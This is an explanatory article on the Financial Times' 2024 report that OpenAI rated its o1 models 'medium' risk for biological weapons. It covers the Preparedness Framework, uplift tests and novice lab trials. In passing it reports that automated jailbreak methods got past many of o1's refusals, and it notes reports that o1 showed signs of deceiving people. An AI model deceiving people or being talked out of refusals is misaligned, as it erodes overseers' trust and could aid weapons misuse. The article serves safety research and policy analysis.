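# Cristina Criddle's 2024 Financial Times report on OpenAI's o1 models and biological weapons risk

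## The September 2024 report and the rating system behind it

On 13 September 2024 the Financial Times published a news story headlined "OpenAI acknowledges new models increase risk of misuse to create bioweapons". The story was about o1, a family of AI models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released the day before. In a safety document published with the models, OpenAI rated them a "medium" risk for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The rating came from the Preparedness Framework, a set of voluntary rules that OpenAI had written in 2023. Those rules allowed OpenAI to release the models with a medium rating, but would have prevented the release if the rating had been one level higher.

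### What the Financial Times published

The story is credited to Cristina Criddle, who covers AI for the paper from San Francisco. She previously reported on technology for the BBC, according to HubSpot's speaker biography, *Cristina Criddle*. The excerpts and summaries in other outlets don't name a reporter, so they don't confirm that she wrote the story or show whether she had a co-author.

The story is behind the paper's paywall. Slashdot, a technology news site, published an excerpt from its opening, which a blog reposted the same day under the title *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024). The rest circulated in paraphrase, chiefly in *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, a summary that Benzinga produced partly with its own writing software and credited to the Financial Times. The account of the opening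 is therefore fairly reliable, but the account of the later parts, including nearly everything from OpenAI's executives, is second-hand.

Criddle reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its latest models "meaningfully" increased the risk of AI being misused to create biological weapons. At the launch that Thursday, OpenAI promoted the models' ability to reason, solve hard mathematical problems and answer scientific research questions. Criddle wrote that the models' medium risk rating was the highest OpenAI had ever given, and that, according to the company, it meant the technology had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. Unnamed experts warned that software able to reason step by step was more dangerous in the hands of bad actors. Criddle also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a scientist at the University of Montreal, in support of a Californian bill on AI safety.

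According to Benzinga, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the paper that the company was being particularly "cautious" about how it introduced o1 to the public because of the model's advanced capabilities. She added that red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weak points) and experts in several scientific fields had tried to push the model to its limits, and that the new models did far better than their predecessors on overall safety measures. Benzinga quotes only the word "cautious" directly. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with ‘medium risk’* (2024) made much the same points three days after the story, without naming the Financial Times. It added that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers would have access to o1, and that OpenAI had judged the model safe to deploy under its own policies.

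OpenAI's documents support much of this. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety document for the release, reports that outside testers had access to successive versions of the models from early August to mid-September 2024, and that their work covered the natural sciences, cybersecurity and attack planning, among other areas. On OpenAI's harder test of whether a model declines harmful requests, o1-preview gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model. The gap was wider on an academic test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), where o1-preview scored 0.84 out of 1 and GPT-4o scored 0.22.

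The same document reports weaker results from tests that used automated methods to rework requests the models had refused. In these tests, o1-preview still refused 44% of the time and o1-mini, its faster sibling, only 15%. All of these figures measure how reliably a model refuses, whereas the CBRN rating depends on how much a model could help someone if it did not refuse. A model can get better at refusing while the help it could give becomes more worrying, and OpenAI's account of o1 describes both changes.

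### What was new in o1

Earlier chatbots such as GPT-4o start answering at once. OpenAI trained o1 to write a long "chain of thought" first, in which it can try an approach, check it and abandon it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to good results. In its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said the model learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, catch its own mistakes and change course when an approach was failing. Performance improved with more of this training and with more time spent working on each question. OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain of thought but kept the full text hidden.

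The September release consisted of o1-preview, an early version of the main model, and o1-mini, which was faster and particularly good at writing code. OpenAI updated the system card when it released the full o1 in December.

OpenAI's launch post reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o got 51% right and o1-preview 73%. The full o1, which OpenAI had tested but not yet released, got 77% and outscored the experts with PhDs whom the company had recruited for comparison. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, scores rose from 60% to 89% in physics and from 40% to 60% in chemistry, but only from 62% to 66% in biology. Biology, the subject closest to the newspaper's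 headline, therefore improved least on this test, although exam questions are weak evidence of whether a model can help with laboratory work.

A model that recites textbook facts gives a malicious user little more than a library or search engine would, but one that can plan across many steps, work out why something failed and fit an explanation to the user's circumstances may give much more. OpenAI connected reasoning to misuse in the system card, writing that the new capabilities "could form the basis for dangerous applications". It also argued that reasoning made the models safer in one respect, because a model that works through a problem before answering can also work through the company's safety rules, and the improved refusal scores are evidence for this.

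### The Preparedness Framework

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. The o1 system card covered refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and bias, along with a separate group of tests under the Preparedness Framework. The medium rating comes from those separate tests.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 to address catastrophic risk, which it defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, as saying, "We really need to have science." The science was still at an early stage, and the framework described its thresholds as "speculative" and open to revision.

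The framework tracks four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity, meaning help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems;
- CBRN threats;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself without human direction.

Each category gets a score of low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI scores a model twice, before and after it applies safeguards, which the framework calls mitigations. The pre-mitigation score is meant to capture the worst known case, so testers may use specially tailored prompts or even retrain the model for misuse. For o1, the pre-mitigation models were research versions without the additional safety training that went into the public release, and the post-mitigation models had that training. If a model scores high before mitigation, OpenAI must tighten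 security so that nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards. The post-mitigation score determines whether the company may release the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the evaluations and treats the results as "indicators", each of which points towards a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, reviews the indicators and uses its judgement to rate each category. When a result meets a threshold, or seems to be approaching one, the group analyses the data further before deciding on a level.

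It is also an internal judgement. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members in consultation with the board. Under the 2023 text, the group's chair forwards each case to the chief executive or a designate, who makes the final decision. Leadership can act without the group, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. The framework does promise audits by independent third parties, at intervals the group sets or when leadership or the board asks for one.

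In September 2024 the group rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium for CBRN and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reported both medium ratings, while the Slashdot excerpt and Benzinga's summary mention only the one for weapons. Under the framework, safeguards were expected to lower the score in most cases, but the group gave the models the same ratings after mitigation as before, "to err on the side of caution" in the system card's words. The published medium ratings therefore do not depend on the safety training having worked.

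### What medium and high meant for CBRN

The framework defines the four levels separately for each category. The CBRN levels are below, each with the consequence for a model that is still at that level after mitigation.

| Level | Definition for CBRN | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | Release permitted |
| Medium | The model gives "meaningfully improved assistance that increases ability for existing experts", meaning specialists in advanced fields related to CBRN, to create "a known CBRN threat" | Release permitted |
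| High | The model "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or gives "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat | No release; development may continue |
| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or helps anyone at all to create a known one, or can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment without human intervention | No release; development stops, apart from work that improves safety |

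The risk levels differ in who receives the help and how new the threat is. Medium covers experts and known threats. A model reaches high if it helps experts go beyond known threats, or if it gives useful help to people with far less training (the framework's example is an introductory undergraduate biology course). The definitions of medium, high and critical all use the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", so it doesn't distinguish between them. OpenAI did not quantify the phrase, though its cybersecurity scale gives a rough benchmark for medium, such as a tool that more than halves the time an operator needs for a key task.

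Under the framework, a medium-risk model might help users learn critical information faster than existing resources would, or explain variations on a step more flexibly. That makes a threat somewhat more accessible, but OpenAI considered the risk limited because experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. A high-risk model would sharply increase the number of people who could attempt something dangerous. OpenAI wrote that this would require "drastic action", above all for biological and chemical threats, where the materials are easier to get than for nuclear ones.

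The group rated o1 medium because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI focused its CBRN testing on biology, which it regarded as the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. That is why the headline could be about biological weapons alone, even though the rating's label covers four kinds of weapon.

The medium rating allowed OpenAI to release o1-preview in ChatGPT and to selected developers on 12 September, the date of the system card. The rating also did not trigger the extra security measures, which begin at a pre-mitigation score of high.

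A high rating would have delayed o1's public release but not necessarily prevented it. OpenAI would have had to hold the models back until safeguards brought the post-mitigation score down to medium, and the same rule applies when the company only forecasts that a model will reach high. The framework lists refusal training and removing material from the training data among the possible safeguards. Under the framework, restricting a model to trusted users could also be enough, so OpenAI might still have released a model rated high before mitigation to a limited group while the general public waited.

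## How the report described the "medium" rating

In the system card, OpenAI explained o1's medium rating for weapons by writing that the models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". It called this risk "limited" because such experts already know their field well, but added that the capability might be an early sign of later developments. OpenAI also wrote that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

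The Financial Times's main statements about the "meaningful" increase in risk, the record rating and the help to experts have a basis in OpenAI's documents, but each leaves out information that affects how alarming it sounds.

### From better assistance to greater risk

The newspaper puts the word "meaningfully" in quotation marks in its opening, but the word does not appear in OpenAI's three-sentence explanation. AINews, a news site, attributed the phrase "meaningfully improved" to the system card. It more likely came from the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI defined medium as "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts, though OpenAI's staff may also have used it when they spoke to the paper.

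In OpenAI's framework, "meaningfully" describes the improvement in the assistance a model provides. In Criddle's account of what the company said, it describes the improvement in experts' ability to create bioweapons, and in the story's opening it describes the increase in the risk that someone will misuse AI. Assistance and ability are closely related, since the framework itself refers to assistance that "increases ability". But OpenAI's finding was about help with planning, which is only one part of making a weapon.

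The model's ability creates a risk only if other premises are also true. Someone with the relevant expertise must want to build a weapon, turn to o1 and get useful answers despite its training to refuse. Planning must also be part of what holds that person back, not just materials, laboratory work or the fear of getting caught.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these premises. The chance that a given expert carries out an attack is the chance that the expert tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert in 100,000 would ever try, and that a model's help raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. The risk from each expert rises by half, a meaningful increase by most standards, but only from two to three in ten million. Whether that matters depends on how many such experts there are and how many people an attack could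 kill.

OpenAI published some evidence on the second premise. Biologists compared the models' answers with those of human experts, but OpenAI gave no overall scores for the safety-trained versions because they consistently refused to answer on certain stages of the process. Outside testers also tried prompts about planning real-world attacks, a broader subject than biology. The models either refused the prompts that the testers rated most severe or answered too poorly to give an attacker a real advantage. Both results make the step from ability to risk less certain, though they don't rule out misuse by a determined expert, particularly as automated methods could still get round many refusals.

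There is still a good case for the newspaper's wording, because OpenAI had already described capability in terms of risk by calling its levels "risk" levels. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o low for biological threats. Five weeks later it rated o1 medium, and it kept that rating for the versions it released to the public. *AI Safety Newsletter #42*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, similarly said that o1's CBRN capabilities "pose higher risks".

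"Increased" and "limited" are also compatible, since a small risk can grow and remain small. The headline is therefore a fair account of the rating, since it said only that the models increase the risk. "Meaningfully" is harder to defend, because most readers will think it describes the size of the danger, which OpenAI called "limited".

### The highest rating OpenAI had ever given

OpenAI had given a medium rating before. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy. A model's overall rating is the highest of its four category ratings, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall.

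OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's articles and chatbots could shift people's opinions on political topics, and compared the results with those of articles by professional writers. The model's material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human material in three of twelve cases. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's text "marginally" crossed into the medium rating, while its voice mode stayed at low.

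The Financial Times's claim is accurate, because no earlier model had scored above medium. But "highest ever" could mislead readers, since o1 only matched the overall record. OpenAI had already rated an earlier model medium for writing that might sway a voter. The o1 rating was a new high for help with a biological weapon, for which OpenAI had rated its previous leading model low.

Some outlets did make the mistake. The Verge's *OpenAI rates its new model “medium” risk*, a short item from the week of the launch, called this the first time OpenAI had rated a model medium. The Verge had reported GPT-4o's medium rating a month earlier, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*. Benzinga repeated the "highest" claim in a summary. *OpenAI’s warnings about risky AI are mostly just marketing*, a sceptical commentary, was more careful. It correctly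 called o1 the first model to qualify as medium "on half the criteria", since o1 was rated medium in two of the four categories.

"Ever" also covered only the nine months since OpenAI introduced the framework, and the company had rated few models under it. No released model could have been rated above "medium" after safeguards, because the framework did not allow OpenAI to release one.

Medium is also the second-lowest of the four levels, and the lowest at which OpenAI considers that a model adds anything important. Describing o1's rating this way is as accurate as calling it the highest OpenAI has ever given, but leaves a very different impression.

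"Medium" remained the highest risk rating OpenAI had given a model until July 2025. That month, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### A rating for four kinds of weapon

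OpenAI focused its CBRN testing on biology, where it saw the lowest barriers to entry, so all the results it published in support of the rating came from tests on biological threats or laboratory biology. It also ran some background tests in chemistry, including one on the structure of organic molecules, but left their results out of the system card. OpenAI did not mention radiological or nuclear weapons in its explanation of the rating.

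The newspaper's headline named only bioweapons, so it was closer to the evidence than OpenAI's own label. A reader who learns that o1 is a medium risk for "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" may reasonably suppose that OpenAI found it useful for building a nuclear bomb, but nothing in the published results supports that.

### Non-experts and the word "acknowledges"

Criddle specified that the people who gained ability were experts, which is the most important qualification in the rating. Her article may also have included OpenAI's statement that the models do not enable non-experts. The statement is absent from the excerpt on Slashdot and from Benzinga's summary, but both are much shorter than the article.

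OpenAI's statement that non-experts don't benefit was missing from the versions that circulated freely, which still matters because many people will have read only those. From the word "experts", a reader learns who benefits, but not that OpenAI considered everyone else and concluded that they don't. Anyone could pay to use o1, so a reader might easily picture an angry amateur with a ChatGPT subscription, a case OpenAI had specifically addressed. The statement was OpenAI's conclusion about its own product, and the evidence for it was open to question, so including it would also have carried a risk, though a smaller one.

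The headline's use of "acknowledge" also affects how the story reads, because the word usually means to admit something, often after someone else has raised it. OpenAI published the rating itself on the day of the launch. This was not entirely spontaneous, since OpenAI had described the GPT-4o card as consistent with voluntary commitments it had made to the White House, but nobody had forced an admission. The verb also implies that the statement after it is true and that OpenAI made it. OpenAI did say that o1 had reached medium. If the word "meaningfully" came from the framework, however, the claim that the *risk* had meaningfully increased was partly the newspaper's inference, presented as the company's admission.

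Other outlets used different verbs. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "classifies" the models as medium risk, and The Verge wrote that it "rates" them that way. When OpenAI made a similar disclosure about ChatGPT agent, Semafor's headline was *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). "Warns" gives the company credit for speaking up, while "acknowledges" suggests reluctance. "Acknowledges" is defensible because OpenAI had promoted o1 for its reasoning and put the weapons rating in a technical document that few customers would open.

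Sceptics of OpenAI's warnings suspected that a company gains something by calling its product dangerous. The medium rating did OpenAI little harm, since it did not delay the release. But a company trying to advertise its model's danger would be unlikely to call the risk "limited" and rule out help to non-experts in the same paragraph.

### What other outlets kept

Two more articles from that September show how much of OpenAI's explanation a general news story could include. Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?* quoted all three sentences. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* was mainly about signs of deception in o1. It called the weapons rating "perhaps more alarming", but immediately gave OpenAI's conclusions about both experts and non-experts. The table shows which of OpenAI's qualifications each outlet included.

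| Outlet | Help is for experts | Threats are already known | Risk is limited | Non-experts not enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzinga | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firstpost | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | Yes | In part: "only" medium, as experts already know a lot | Yes |
| Sherwood News | Yes | Yes, but contradicted by its own paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| The Verge | Yes | In part: refers to "reproduction" of threats | No | Yes |

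All five articles kept the word "experts". The other qualifications appeared mainly in the articles that drew directly on the system card. Benzinga was summarising the Financial Times, and Firstpost probably relied on the newspaper too, since its article follows the original closely and includes the same remarks by Murati and Bengio. Benzinga added a mention of a January 2024 study that had found OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 model to be of limited use for developing bioweapons.

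Firstpost's headline went much further than the Financial Times, saying that o1 "can create bioweapons" and leaving out the human expert. A model that could do that unaided would be rated critical, two levels above medium. OpenAI had tested whether the models could complete much simpler laboratory tasks through a computer, such as ordering from suppliers, and concluded that they could not yet automate such work. The article itself was more accurate, saying that the models let experts develop bioweapons "more effectively".

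Sherwood News made a smaller mistake with a similar effect. It wrote that OpenAI had released the model anyway because it only helps "really smart experts make novel biological threats". OpenAI had written "known", not "novel". Helping experts develop novel threats would have earned o1 a high rating, one level above medium. Sherwood had quoted the correct wording just above, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake.

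## Whether OpenAI's tests supported the rating

OpenAI rated the o1 models medium risk because it concluded that they could help experts, which put them above low, but did not enable non-experts, which kept them below high. The evidence for the second conclusion was weaker than for the first, although it needed to be stronger. If OpenAI was wrong about non-experts, it had released models that its own rules told it to hold back, whereas a mistake about experts would only have meant that it had published a needless warning.

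### Whether o1 helped experts

OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare models' written answers to long questions about biological threats with answers by human experts. For each pair, the judges decided which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The standard for comparison was fairly high, because OpenAI took each human answer from the three highest-scoring answers that experts with internet access had written for an earlier test. It collected 5,575 comparisons across five models: GPT-4o, and o1-preview and o1-mini, each with and without safety training.

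The version of o1-preview without safety training beat the experts on accuracy 72% of the time, while GPT-4o was roughly level with them at 52%. On ease of understanding, o1-preview won 70% of comparisons and GPT-4o won 61%. On ease of execution, o1-mini won 80%, o1-preview 74% and GPT-4o 54%.

With that many comparisons, the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody carried out the procedures, so the judges could only predict "ease of execution". Judges can also prefer a more detailed answer that is no more correct, and OpenAI's outside testers had noticed that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because it gave more detail. A model that writes better answers than an expert also may not improve that expert's work, since the expert may already know most of what it writes.

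OpenAI came closer to measuring how much the model helps in a trial with six biologists, who spent a week answering similar questions in conversation with o1-preview, again without safety training. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they would not have found online. The biologists also reported invented citations and trouble with very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. OpenAI had described the trial as a test of how well experts perform with the model compared with without it, but it published their opinions and not their scores, so the results show that experts can find uses for the model but not how much it improves their work.

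In another test, OpenAI had o1-preview grade the models' answers to questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Both o1 models did well on four stages, often far better than GPT-4o, and poorly on the other. As the grader, o1-preview might have favoured answers in its own style, although OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's.

Together, these results reasonably support a medium rating, which required only that a model meaningfully help people who already had most of the skill. The support is weakest at the boundary between low and medium. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low even though it was already about as accurate as experts with internet access. The system card gives no win rate separating the two ratings, so the advisory group had to judge how much improvement was enough.

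### Whether the tests ruled out help to non-experts

The hands-on skills that OpenAI said its models "cannot replace" are largely tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. But a model could reach the high level without replacing those skills if it could coach a beginner through the work, spotting mistakes and suggesting fixes. When OpenAI released o1, it had no laboratory results on whether o1 could do this, and it reported three multiple-choice tests instead.

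Luca Righetti, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, examined the three tests in October 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had funded two of them. Righetti argued that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. For example, a learner who fails the written driving test is probably not ready for the road, though a learner who passes may not be ready either. Someone who fails a racing driver's exam may still be able to drive to the shops.

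The table shows the scores for near-final versions of o1-preview. OpenAI had each model answer every question 32 times and scored its most common answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, before safety training | o1-preview, after safety training | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | No score published in 2024 |
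| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | About 60%, with specialist software |

ProtocolQA has 108 questions about faults in ordinary laboratory protocols. Righetti considered answering them easier than coaching a novice, so a clear failure by the model would have been good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, about two questions better than the experts. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score.

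Later results gave OpenAI's position more support. In July 2025, OpenAI reported results on a harder version of the same questions, in which models had to write their own short answers. It also gave this version to 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model OpenAI tested scored lower, so the multiple-choice format had probably made o1 look closer to an expert than it was. But Righetti pointed to a separate troubleshooting test, missing from OpenAI's report, on which o1-preview scored 36% and human experts scored about 38%, though those experts were graduate students.

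The tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, asks about details that people normally learn only by working in the field. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o before safety training, but the lead was 2.4 percentage points and vanished in the safety-trained version. The greater problem was that OpenAI published no expert score, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a score of 69% fell short of expert performance. Righetti suspected that it might already match it.

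OpenAI's July 2025 report on ChatGPT agent gives expert scores for what appears to be the same test. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, while a scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63%. If the scoring was comparable, o1-preview had done better than at least four in five individual experts. GPT-4o had too, although OpenAI rated it low. Either both models already had much of a specialist's know-how, or the questions do not capture what stops a beginner. In either case, the test did not show that o1 couldn't help a beginner.

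**Cloning Scenarios**, which involves planning work with DNA in several steps, is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview was clearly worse than experts. Its score was about halfway between theirs and the 20% that guessing would produce. But this test may well be harder than the real task. Its creators wanted to know whether AI could assist professional biologists, who typically need 10 minutes to an hour per question, and some weapons would not require this kind of work. The test also has only 33 questions, so a score of 39.4% means 13 correct answers. Righetti wondered whether the measurement was faulty, because four of the five model versions got exactly that score, but ties are less surprising when each question is worth about three percentage points.

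All three tests measured a model working alone, whereas the danger comes from a person working with it. Righetti noted that in an earlier OpenAI test, novices had scored 20–30% on long biology questions with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on what seemed to be a similar test. Better tools might also raise a model's score, although the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, gave o1-preview DNA software and found no clear effect on its Cloning Scenarios score.

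Righetti concluded that the published tests could not show whether o1-preview had reached the high level, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Righetti was criticizing the evidence, not concluding that o1 was dangerous when used by a novice. Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check, which other companies often did not do.

### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI knew that written tests were a poor substitute for laboratory work. In July 2024, two months before o1's release, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The study was meant to measure how much GPT-4o, including its voice and vision features, helped experts and novices carry out safe laboratory tasks. OpenAI observed that describing a technique in writing is much easier than performing it correctly. In the o1 system card, it said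 the laboratory tests were still in development.

The novice results appeared in December 2025, fifteen months after the release. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to complete a routine task with bacteria. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three people in the o1 group finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group.

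That result is the opposite of what OpenAI's statement about non-experts suggests, but ten people are far too few to settle the question. If o1 had made no difference, chance alone would have put three or more of the four successes in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, so the results do not show how either group would have done without help.

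They learned more from watching people work. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with audio and video distracted the volunteers and kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Using o1 with its web research mode seemed to fix this, but some people found that its long answers slowed the work down.

The pilot did not include the experts OpenAI had planned to study, and in its final form it did not use GPT-4o's voice and vision. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) nevertheless presented the novice work as part of the partnership with OpenAI.

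### From medium to High

The full version of o1, released in December 2024, was also rated below "high". OpenAI rewrote its rules the following April. Its new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the "low" and "medium" levels, one of which o1 had received, because they had played no operational part in the company's work.

The revision also made the distinction between experts and novices more important. A model now has "High capability" in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help that enables someone with a basic technical background to create a known threat. Helping an expert develop a new threat used to qualify as high too, but OpenAI dropped that criterion and kept only the stricter version that already counted as critical. OpenAI also fixed the point of comparison at the tools available in 2021, because otherwise each model might seem to add little if its predecessor was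 already helpful. OpenAI now treats any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, which addresses part of Righetti's complaint.

By June 2025, OpenAI was less confident about the laboratory barrier. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it warned that upcoming models would probably reach High, though o3, a successor to o1, had not. It wrote that access to laboratories and materials was still an obstacle but not an absolute one, and that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a weapon. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Anthropic, a rival developer, had announced new precautions for Claude 4 in May.

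Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, released that July, was the first OpenAI product classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and that small improvements could together push a model past it even if none looked important alone. Its seven outside experts still thought the agent would most help people with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

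The biggest change was in how OpenAI handled uncertainty. In 2024, it had no proof that o1 could help novices, and it kept the model's rating below High. In 2025, it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent despite having no definitive proof that the model could help novices. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised this as a precautionary approach in *Risky Business*.

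Treating models as High has since become routine. OpenAI did so for GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025 and, in July 2026, for all three models covered by its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including the cheapest. A month later, it updated two of them and again treated both as High. By September, the headline concern was cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the company's first Critical rating, which is in that category.

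### What happened when novices tried

The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. Righetti was one of its senior authors. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked, which made the comparison fairly close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Most of the models were newer than o1-preview, and all ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks representing the skills needed to produce a virus.

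Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. For growing cells, the success rates were 69% with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from modestly lower to 2.6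 times as high.

The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Participants in the AI group became less convinced over time that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

This is better evidence for OpenAI's 2024 conclusion than anything in the o1 system card. If stronger models did not noticeably help novices finish in 2025, o1-preview probably would not have either. But OpenAI did not have this evidence when it made its decision, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, since models improve and people get better at using them. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects.

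Results from computer-based tasks are more worrying. In a study by Scale Labs, the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI consistently beat novices with only internet search, and trained experts on several tests. The models' refusals did little to stop the novices from getting most of the relevant information. AI may therefore have removed much of the knowledge barrier but less of the practical one.

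Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research institute, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a practical barrier. They think language models can put into words what makes a difficult technical project succeed. They questioned three models from 2024, including GPT-4o but not o1, and judged that these could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

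Their evidence is that the models gave accurate instructions, whereas the 2026 trial tested whether beginners could act on the models' answers. The trial does support part of their argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one participant in 17 completed the whole sequence of core tasks, with or without AI.

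## Expert comment and the argument for legislation

In Criddle's story, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his research on machine learning, made the case for legislation. Benzinga reported that he had pointed to the urgency of laws like SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. According to Firstpost, he and others also warned that the risks would keep growing as AI advanced unless developers adopted strong safety measures. Both outlets paraphrased his comments.

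The following week, Bengio gave Business Insider a statement about signs that o1 could deceive people. In *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024), he wrote that scientists do not know how to make sure AI will "behave as intended", and that "regulatory oversight is necessary right now" for that reason. The statement is easy to mistake for the missing quotation, but it was not about o1's rating for weapons.

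Bengio had also backed SB 1047 before o1 was released. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that he signed a letter of support in August 2024 with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In Fortune that month, Bengio (2024) called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". His comment to the Financial Times therefore shows how a committed supporter of the bill interpreted the rating, which did not change his position.

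### From the rating to a law

Bengio's reported comment states a conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it. The reconstruction below draws on his other writing from 2024; he did not set out the argument in this form.

1. OpenAI's newest models can help experts reproduce a known biological threat.
2. Models will keep improving, so later ones will give more help, and to more people.
3. Rules that companies write for themselves are not enough to control this danger.
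4. A law such as SB 1047 would control it better, at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, the law should require safeguards, and the o1 rating makes it more urgent to pass one.

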